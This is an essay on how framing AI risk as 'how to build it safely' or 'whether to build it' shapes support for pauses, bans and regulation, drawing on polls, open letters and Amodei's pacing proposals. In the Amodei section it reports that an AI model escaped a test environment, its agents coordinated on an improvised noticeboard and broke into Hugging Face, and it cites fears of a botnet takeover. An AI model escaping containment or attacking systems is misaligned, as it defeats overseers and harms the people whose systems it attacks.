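# "Build it safely" or "should it be built": how the framing of AI risk affects support for pausing, slowing or regulating AI

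## The two questions, and what a framing effect is

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous disagree about what to ask the public. Some ask how companies can build it safely. This "how" question assumes that somebody will build it, so discussion turns to testing, security and audits. Others ask whether anybody should build it yet, or at all. Most people who ask this "whether" question are thinking of superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

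The choice of question could change how many people support pausing, slowing, regulating or banning frontier development (training AI systems more capable than any that exist). Psychologists and communication researchers have studied these framing effects for more than forty years. But no published experiment appears to compare these two questions directly, so most claims about them are inferred from experiments and polls about something slightly different.

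### One policy, put both ways

A real case is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the web page is dated later than the launch), quotes one signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, describing the same text as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

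A pollster could turn each description into a question, such as "Should the government prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it?" and "What safety measures should the government require before a company builds superintelligence?" To answer the first, a respondent has to accept that a government could stop the work and that superintelligence can be distinguished from the rest of AI. Answering the second means accepting that adequate safety measures exist or will exist, and that building goes ahead once a company has taken them. Respondents therefore can't use the second question to say that superintelligence should never be built.

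Russell's description also omits public consent, one of the Statement's two conditions, and keeps only the technical one. Public consent is hard to express as a safety measure, so it tends to be left out when somebody translates the "whether" question into the "how" question.

The institute's own pages differ slightly on what would be prohibited. The Statement's site says superintelligence would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release says it outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would meet only the press release's definition, so two polls that used different definitions would be about different systems.

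### What a frame is

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a definition that covers both of those poll questions. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more noticeable in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A single text need not include all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

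The two AI questions differ in the same ways. With the "how" question, the problem is unsafe engineering, the likely cause is haste, the blame falls on developers who skip precautions, and the remedy is more precaution. With the "whether" question, the problem is the project itself, the cause is a few companies' decision to pursue it, the complaint is that they decided for everyone, and the remedies include not building it.

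Entman considered what a frame leaves out as important as what it includes. In the American debate before the war with Iraq over Kuwait, he wrote, the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war likely later. He argued that because journalists did not cover negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, few people took it up, and so politicians felt no pressure to consider it. If the "how" question works in this way, lawmakers might hear no demand for a ban simply because nobody had offered one. This is a hypothesis about AI, which the Iraq debate illustrates from another field and without a comparison group.

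He also did not claim that frames always work. Finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced any readers, because readers bring their own beliefs. Someone with strong views on civil liberties may reject compulsory medical testing however a pollster words the question.

### What can differ between two wordings

Researchers use "framing" for several manipulations that have rather little in common, and the differences matter for what an AI experiment could show.

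The most famous manipulation changes the words and leaves the facts alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak of disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes:

- Programme A would save 200 people. 72% chose it.
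- Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 28% chose it.

Another group of 155 read the same story with these options:

- Under programme C, 400 people would die. 22% chose it.
- Under programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. 78% chose it.

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C are the same option, as are B and D. All four have an expected 200 survivors. Yet support for the certain option fell from 72% for A to 22% for C. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the reference point from which people judge outcomes. When outcomes are described as lives saved, they look like gains, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. When they are described as deaths, they look like losses, and people will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Each participant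 in these two groups saw only one version, so the experiment shows that the majorities in the two groups made opposite choices, but not that any individual was inconsistent.

Versions of a message can also differ in which considerations they stress, and these versions are not equivalent. Entman's example comes from the political scientists Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock. A majority of the American public supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question emphasized civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question emphasized public health. A respondent whose answer depends on which question she read has made no logical mistake. She has two conflicting reasons, and the question brought one of them to mind.

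Pew Research Center, in its guide to writing survey questions, warns that the choice of answer options, their description, their number and their order can all influence how people respond. Suppose one poll offers "require safety tests" and "leave it to the companies", and a second poll adds "prohibit it". Support for safety tests may well fall in the second poll even if nobody's opinion has changed, because some of the people who chose tests in the first would have preferred a prohibition.

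Compared with a "how" message, a "whether" message raises different considerations (consent and the loss of control) and adds an option ("do not build it"). If one group read a "how" message and chose among guardrails, while another read a "whether" message and chose among guardrails and a ban, a gap between them would be very hard to interpret, because either the message or the extra option could have caused it. An experimenter could separate the two effects with four groups, crossing the message ("how" or "whether") with the list of options (with or without a ban). Comparing people who saw the same list would then show the effect of the message. A simpler design gives everyone the same list and varies only the message, but it can't measure the effect of leaving an option out.

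Studies of equivalent wordings don't establish that a ban will sound better than guardrails. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in which a hypothetical vaccine cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as working fully against one of two equally likely strains. Removing a danger appealed more than shrinking it, even though the protection was the same under both descriptions. A ban and a testing rule offer different protection, so a respondent who prefers one of them may simply have a view about policy.

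### How researchers measure a framing effect

A framing effect is the difference in answers between comparable groups that saw the same issue presented differently. Researchers usually measure it with a split-sample experiment, a survey that randomly assigns people to one wording or another. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, knowledge of AI and everything else, so a gap larger than chance would usually produce can be attributed to the wording.

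Here is an invented example. A pollster sends a "whether" message to 1,000 people and a "how" message to another 1,000, then asks all of them whether they support a pause. In the "whether" group 60% say yes, and in the "how" group 55%. The estimated effect is 5 percentage points. To see how far chance alone could have moved it, the pollster computes the standard error of the difference between two proportions:

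$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. (If the pollster repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.) Zero is just outside the interval, and a true effect of one point would fit these invented data about as well as a true effect of nine. With 500 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −1 to 11, and the pollster could not rule out that the wording had no effect. In the disease problem the gap is 50 points, and the same arithmetic gives an interval from roughly 40 to 60, if one treats classrooms of students as random samples.

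Comparing two separate polls can't isolate a framing effect. If one firm finds 60% support for a ban in March and another finds 55% support for a pause in June, the five-point gap may come from the wording, the sample, the news in between or because a ban and a pause are different policies.

Results from one experiment also don't automatically apply to another, because *framing* can mean changing a word or an argument. *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (2022), a review of the experimental literature, describes the field as fragmented and builds a model in which researchers can alter the frame in different units of text.

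Even a well-measured framing effect doesn't show which answer is the real one. Entman imagined an issue that wins 40% approval under one frame, 50% under another and 60% under a third. Searching for the frame closest to the public's "real" sentiments seemed futile to him, because people who disagree about the issue will also disagree about which frame is accurate and fair. Any figure for support of an AI ban is therefore a measure of support under a particular wording, even when that wording is sensible.

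### From guardrails to a permanent ban

"Support for regulation" can mean support for almost anything, so the policies need separating by what each would still permit.

| Policy | What developers may still do | When the restriction ends | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Train and sell any system, if they follow rules on matters such as testing, incident reporting and audits | The rules stay in force | How |
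| Slowdown, or pacing | Train more capable systems at a deliberately reduced speed | When whoever set the limit lifts it | How, and how fast |
| Pause | Everything except some frontier development | After a temporary stop | Whether to go on now |
| Conditional prohibition | Everything except the kind of system it covers | When reality meets the stated conditions | Both |
| Permanent ban | Everything except the kind of system it covers | Never | Whether |

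The rows run from looser to tighter only if they all apply to the same systems, and in practice they often do not. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue, that systems already on the market could stay there, and that the line might be a threshold of computing power used in training. The pause would have stopped every training run at the frontier, even though these terms sound mild. The 2025 prohibition sounds far harsher but covers only superintelligence, so a company could keep training better models as long as they fell short of it. Hardin's press release presents the prohibition as an alternative to "slowing down AI development".

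These categories also overlap. A rule that a company must pass safety tests is a guardrail, but if the company fails them, the rule works as a pause for that company. "Pacing" is an even looser term. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* calls it vague and notes that it could cover many measures.

A conditional prohibition is the odd one in the table, because it answers both questions at once. Whether to build superintelligence? Not yet. How? In a way that satisfies the conditions. One can state it as "prohibit unless" or as "permit only if", and the two are logically equivalent, which makes this the one policy on the list that an experimenter could test in the manner of the disease problem. (Some care with the wording is necessary. "Not lifted before" sets a minimum, so "permit as soon as" would promise more than the Statement does.)

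The policy also attracts supporters who want different things. Someone who expects proof of safety within five years can support it as a strict licensing rule, while someone who thinks such proof will never come can support it as an effectively permanent ban. A poll that reports one percentage for the policy counts both groups together.

### The public statements, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, raises both questions. The "whether" question appears near the top: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The signatories held that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. Their demand was narrower, a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to the pause. During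 those months, laboratories and independent experts would address the "how" question by writing shared safety protocols under which systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, the signatories wanted guardrails that included audits, liability for harm and a regulator for AI. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page reports 31,810 signatures.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that raised neither question. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Entman's terms, the statement defines a problem and ranks it but names no remedy. It was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in their preamble that people found it difficult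 to voice such concerns and that they hoped to "open up discussion". The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did scientists who had signed the pause letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, suggested a remedy in the press release, saying it was not too early "to put guardrails in place".

The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, *Fortune*). It puts the prohibition first and makes the safety standard a condition for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

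On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full text with its 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

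Mowshowitz thought the letter's wording was masterful because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. The signatories' comments support this view. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", calling it a framing device that assumes AI is a good thing in need of a little extra care. Mowshowitz found this too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

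News editors then reframed the letter. 6abc ran a CNN wire story under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), while The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. The same thing had happened in June, when Anthropic's researchers wrote that they would welcome "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. Häggström, a mathematician who wants the race to superintelligence stopped as soon as possible, complained in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that headlines around the world had turned this into a call for a pause. Many people will have seen only the headlines, so the frame that reached them may not have been the one the signatories chose.

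Pacing soon attracted people who had worked on guardrails. In a letter dated 4 September 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework. They wanted the laboratories to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

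## The case for asking how to build it safely

People who lead with the "how" question think it requires less agreement from an audience. Someone who hopes for new medicines, worries about China or dismisses talk of extinction can still agree that somebody should test a powerful system before a company releases it. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that testing before release, export controls on chips and action on job losses all had "common-sense appeal" across the political spectrum.

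On this view, guardrails can also become law sooner, because some already have. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wants frontier developers to test their models, summarise the results in public and publish a safety framework, and notes that California and New York law already require this. Amodei's essay of the same name describes political institutions as very slow. If legislators are that slow, advocates have good reason to start with rules that two states have already written.

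A ban would give up any benefits the technology might bring, and people who take the "how" position often expect those benefits to be large. Amodei (2026), whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

Finally, people can support a testing rule without believing in catastrophe. The Institute for Progress made 23 recommendations in its report on automated AI research, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* appears to list the same ones. A low-regret measure is one that people would be glad of even if the danger turned out to be small. The list includes technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, and better ways to recover from disruption by AI. It also calls on Congress to ensure that companies can build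 data centres in America, which an opponent of frontier development would be unlikely to support.

### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly because AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

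His other reason is an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, and its agents coordinated on a noticeboard they improvised and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out about 17,600 operations. The company had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

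He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei suggests METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangers. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* mentions desks, badges and company laptops.
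2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. One device is a checkpoint: according to CzechCrunch, a model that could escape ordinary containment would have to pass certification before the company went further. Competitors who agreed to this might look like a cartel, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption from antitrust law.
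3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column by Aditya Sinha, describes four ascending levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei calls an agreement on a global pause "unlikely", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports.

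Amodei wants laws. Because they take time, he also wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

### What the plan takes for granted

Amodei starts by arguing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. This framing makes continued building the middle course and leaves only its speed to discuss. Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thinks society must have a say, but in how people use the technology. He comes closest to asking whether AI should be built when he writes that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

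His objection to the 2023 pause letter assumes that the pause would be for safety research. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument if only researchers need the time, but governments that wanted to negotiate a treaty could have used a pause in 2023 however weak the models were.

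In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the question was always how to build AI as well as whether to build it, because builders and governments can change the odds, unlike in a roll of dice. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

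Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei thinks it would be, the disagreement is about feasibility, and a credible Chinese offer to join might settle it. Otherwise, his objection rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be built safely, and no treaty would remove it.

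Amodei's proposals in the sequel are considerably stricter than "build carefully" suggests. He wants a law that would let the government block a release, or even training inside a company, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, where he works and which models the course of AI development. The project's median estimate is that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. Amodei himself hopes for a year or two, although his other measures could add to the delay. Lifland supports most of the plan, but he thinks that getting the risk very low will take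 many years of slowdown, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He and Amodei disagree about how long the safety work will take, and the case for asking how to build AI safely is much stronger if Amodei is right.

Specific rules can also have their own weaknesses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. He also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineer at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

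The charge is partly unfair, since Amodei called on governments to require the same access at other companies and was outlining legislation by November. But it does apply to the period when access was voluntary. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that the laboratories were letting evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

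### The Engagious dial tests

The best direct evidence on how the public responds to the "how to build it safely" message comes from Engagious, a message-testing firm. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The firm recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows researchers which passages please or annoy them.

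Engagious recommends a script in a fixed order. It opens with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. Then come emerging problems, with the Hugging Face attack as the example. Future risks follow, including catastrophes that people cause with AI, people who use AI to gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans by itself. The script ends with six policies:

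- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI laboratories have to disclose worrying incidents.
- Every AI company keeps a "kill switch" for shutting its systems down in an emergency.
- The United States imposes stronger export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get a stronger role in decisions about data centres.

In the first round, participants supported all six rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. This is the strongest evidence for the "how" case. But Engagious had planned from the start to raise present-day worries before anything else. The result therefore suggests that worry about jobs and children is enough to win support for these rules, but it doesn't show whether people with no worries at all would back them.

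The first script failed to make catastrophe seem plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei, on the theory that people who run AI companies would be credible. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". The danger had sounded like conjecture in July, but now it sounded like something that had already happened.

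Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. This fits the claim that concrete guardrails can win over people who dislike regulation in principle. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

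Two smaller findings count against the "how" case. Engagious also tested an opposing, techno-optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. Advocates who open with the cures they expect from AI, as Amodei does, may be using one of their weaker arguments, at least with audiences like these. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to continue developing AI, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement goes well beyond any of the six policies, so some participants might have accepted stronger measures than those on the list.

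These findings come from focus groups, and the report gives no participant numbers, percentages or named sponsor. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed more than the witnesses between rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Any of these changes, or differences between the groups of participants, could have made the second script more persuasive.

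Engagious's tests cannot show whether asking how to build AI safely works better or worse than asking whether to build it. Some small groups responded well to one "how" script, but no script called for a ban, and none of the six policies was a pause or a prohibition.

### Good policy, bad politics

An older argument for the "how" question is that demanding a pause may be bad politics, even though a pause may well be good policy. On this view, advocates have limited time and credibility, and if they use them on a demand that sounds extreme, they may lose the vote and discredit the milder rules they could have won.

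Amodei makes a version of this argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay, he complained that some of the people most worried about AI had put others off by sounding like preachers or science fiction writers, and had demanded drastic measures on too little evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as blaming them for the backlash against AI safety, and accused Amodei of "narrowing the window of potential actions". The Engagious tests offer a little evidence against Amodei's complaint about language. Participants in August brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* on their own, and Engagious thinks the script's frankness about Hollywood gave them a familiar reference point.

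Amodei's moderation won him allies whom a call for a ban probably would not have. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reported support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sinha gave these endorsements little weight because none named a rate, so the three men gave up nothing by making them. He also noted that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of the essay, although a voluntary White House accord followed that month. Even a modest demand met determined opposition, which weakens the argument for moderation, because the political disadvantage of asking for a pause is only the *extra* opposition it provokes.

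Researchers who had polled Americans early on replied more directly to the argument, agreeing that regulation was probably easier to advocate than a pause, but by less than one might imagine. They estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and that 70% thought AI should be regulated. Some of that gap may come from the answer options, since a fifth of respondents were neutral on the pause, while the regulation question seems to have had no neutral answer. Among people who took a side, about 67% supported the pause and 77% supported regulation.

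Those figures don't refute the argument, which is about politics. A poll can't measure how hard companies will lobby or how much a senator will risk. But judgements about what is politically possible can go out of date quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going, but by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

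## The case for asking whether it should be built

People who start by asking whether superintelligence should be built object that asking how to build it safely skips that decision. Suppose a town council asks residents how a new motorway can pass the school safely. Residents can suggest barriers, a lower speed limit or a tunnel, but nobody has asked them whether they want the motorway. Similarly, someone who asks only how companies can build superintelligence safely has conceded that companies will build it.

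People can make this concession without stating it, so it is easy to miss. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds it in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on the race to build advanced AI. According to the post, Aschenbrenner treats power as something the free world must win, and hardly considers that this power might be bad for everyone, including whoever wins it.

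In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, urged the industry to rethink the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's essay but pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian thought the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models immediately, negotiate a deal with China and let society deliberate. But that would take power away from industry leaders, and he wanted democratic government to set the agenda instead.

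So the complaint is partly about who decides. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, said in Hardin's press release, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." On this view, a company that invites the public to discuss safety measures has still kept for itself the decision whether to build the systems.

Some people who hold this view think that even strict rules would be inadequate. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that "regulation is not enough" and called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier development. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not reduce the danger. That claim holds only if a slowdown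 wouldn't give researchers enough time to learn how to make the systems safer.

Asking how to build AI safely can also lead to a decision not to build it. Amodei's proposed law, for example, would let the government block a training run. The two sides then differ mostly about the default. Under Amodei's law, a company may build unless the government finds an unacceptable risk, while under the Statement on Superintelligence, nobody may build until scientists and the public agree.

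### The book site's four problems

The fullest defence of asking bluntly comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. On the book's website, Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, answers people who think that advocates should hide this fear and talk about job loss, terrorists with chatbots or the water that data centres use. He finds four problems with that approach:

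1. It isn't honest, and people are good at spotting dishonesty. An advocate who thinks an issue is secondary will argue about it unconvincingly, for the same reasons that she thinks it secondary. Listeners will decide that she is confused or hiding something, and won't want her as an ally in either case.
2. It is probably unnecessary. Soares has spoken to elected officials since mid-2023, and he reports that frank conversation about superintelligence goes far better than redirecting to issues such as deepfakes. At one dinner the worried guests brought up terrorists, and a sitting official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity, and that somebody might build within three years.
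3. Remedies for the other issues don't address superintelligence. A law against deepfakes would leave companies free to train more capable systems.
4. Time is plausibly short, so advocates may not have years in which to lead people from familiar issues up to superintelligence.

The first problem has two parts. One is a claim about honesty, which would hold even if softened messages worked very well. The other, that listeners notice, is an empirical claim about persuasion, as is the second problem. The third problem is about policy. The fourth combines a forecast about AI with a guess about how slowly people change their minds.

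The honesty argument applies only to people who share the fear. Someone who worries mainly about jobs is being honest when she talks about jobs, and someone who expects companies to build AI safely would be dishonest if he called for a ban because it polled well. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that MIRI and the advocates of gradual measures both sincerely believe what they say, and that each side also thinks its own message is better public relations. Since each side's view of what persuades the public matches what it already believes, we need better evidence than either side's impressions.

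Soares's evidence on persuasion is his own experience. The officials he met had presumably agreed to hear about AI, which makes them an unusual audience, and nobody gave a comparable group the softened version. He and Yudkowsky admit they have no expertise in "effective politicking". They also say they have watched acquaintances pitch the terrorism problem to policymakers for years, and that these pitches have produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence. But plain speech hasn't prevented it either. By September 2026 it had led to bills in Britain and America, but neither had become law.

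The third problem is the most persuasive, though it needs a qualification from MIRI's own researchers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so people who don't fear a takeover might still support one. An advocate can honestly mention jobs as a reason for a halt as long as she asks for the halt, because remedies for lesser harms like these would not produce one.

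People can speak plainly about extinction without asking whether AI should be built. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement mentioned extinction but did not call for a ban, and Amodei talks about catastrophe while asking how to build AI. If Soares is right that frank talk works, it could help both those who ask how to build AI and those who ask whether to build it.

### Does talk of extinction make people give up?

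One objection to the book's approach is that telling people everyone will die may make them fatalistic. This is an objection to the framing, and it would apply even if a ban were excellent policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their reply with the conditional in their book's title. Everyone dies *if* anyone builds it, so people can survive by not building it. If Anyone Builds It also answers "No" to the question of whether the situation is hopeless.

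People who ask the "whether" question can in turn accuse those who ask only "how?" of fatalism. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, describes a camp whose members think superintelligence is inevitable and therefore want their own company or country to build it first. That belief makes "how?" seem like the only question worth asking. Asking people whether to build it at least makes it clear that they can say no.

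None of this shows how ordinary listeners react. A commenter on one of Mowshowitz's posts guessed that the public was exhausted by twenty years of warnings that the world was about to end, and would ignore this one until a real catastrophe happened. Researchers could test that guess by asking readers of each message whether they thought anyone could still change the outcome.

### Häggström's divide

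People have little reason to ask whether superintelligence should be built unless they believe it is possible. Häggström thinks many critics of AI don't believe it is. His essay is about the resulting split between people who think AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough and people who think it is dangerous because it is quickly becoming too intelligent.

The first camp Häggström describes worries about biased decisions on loans and job applications, systems that make things up, and the degradation of human language. Its members often dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots" or "glorified autocomplete", and rarely take the pace of progress seriously. The second camp, which includes Häggström, does not deny those problems but thinks some may fade as systems improve. It worries about AI that outperforms people in more and more occupations and may eventually challenge humanity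 for control.

This division differs from the one between "how" and "whether". Amodei and Soares both belong to Häggström's second camp, since both fear AI because of what it will be able to do, but they disagree about whether to build it. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist quoted by Common Dreams, seems closer to the first camp. She wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger was the "technofascists" who control the technology. Whether anybody should build superintelligence is therefore probably not a practical question for her.

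Häggström thinks critics who play down what AI can do cause real damage. He wants governments to stop the AI race, which will take political pressure, and he argues that people won't apply that pressure until they understand how much could go wrong. In his view, these critics undermine that understanding and help the companies they dislike. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at attacking computer systems. He says some critics played down the model's competence, even though that competence was what made it dangerous.

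Häggström used to think that the two camps could form a united front, since both criticise the companies and want far-reaching regulation, but he has become less confident. He is an opponent of the first camp, and some of its members would dispute his claim that they usually offer no argument at all. Still, his doubt is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the largest possible coalition. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they advise against a simpler "anti-AI" message that would also oppose AI art and robotic weapons, because every added demand drives away people who disagree with it. They note that East and West cooperated against nuclear war even though each considered the other a terrible threat. The comparison is weaker here because many in Häggström's first camp don't believe in superintelligence, whereas both sides in the cold war believed in nuclear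 weapons.

Häggström favors stopping soon because nobody can identify the ideal moment to stop, which would be just before the point of no return. People will therefore stop too early or too late, and he prefers too early.

### A prohibition with two conditions

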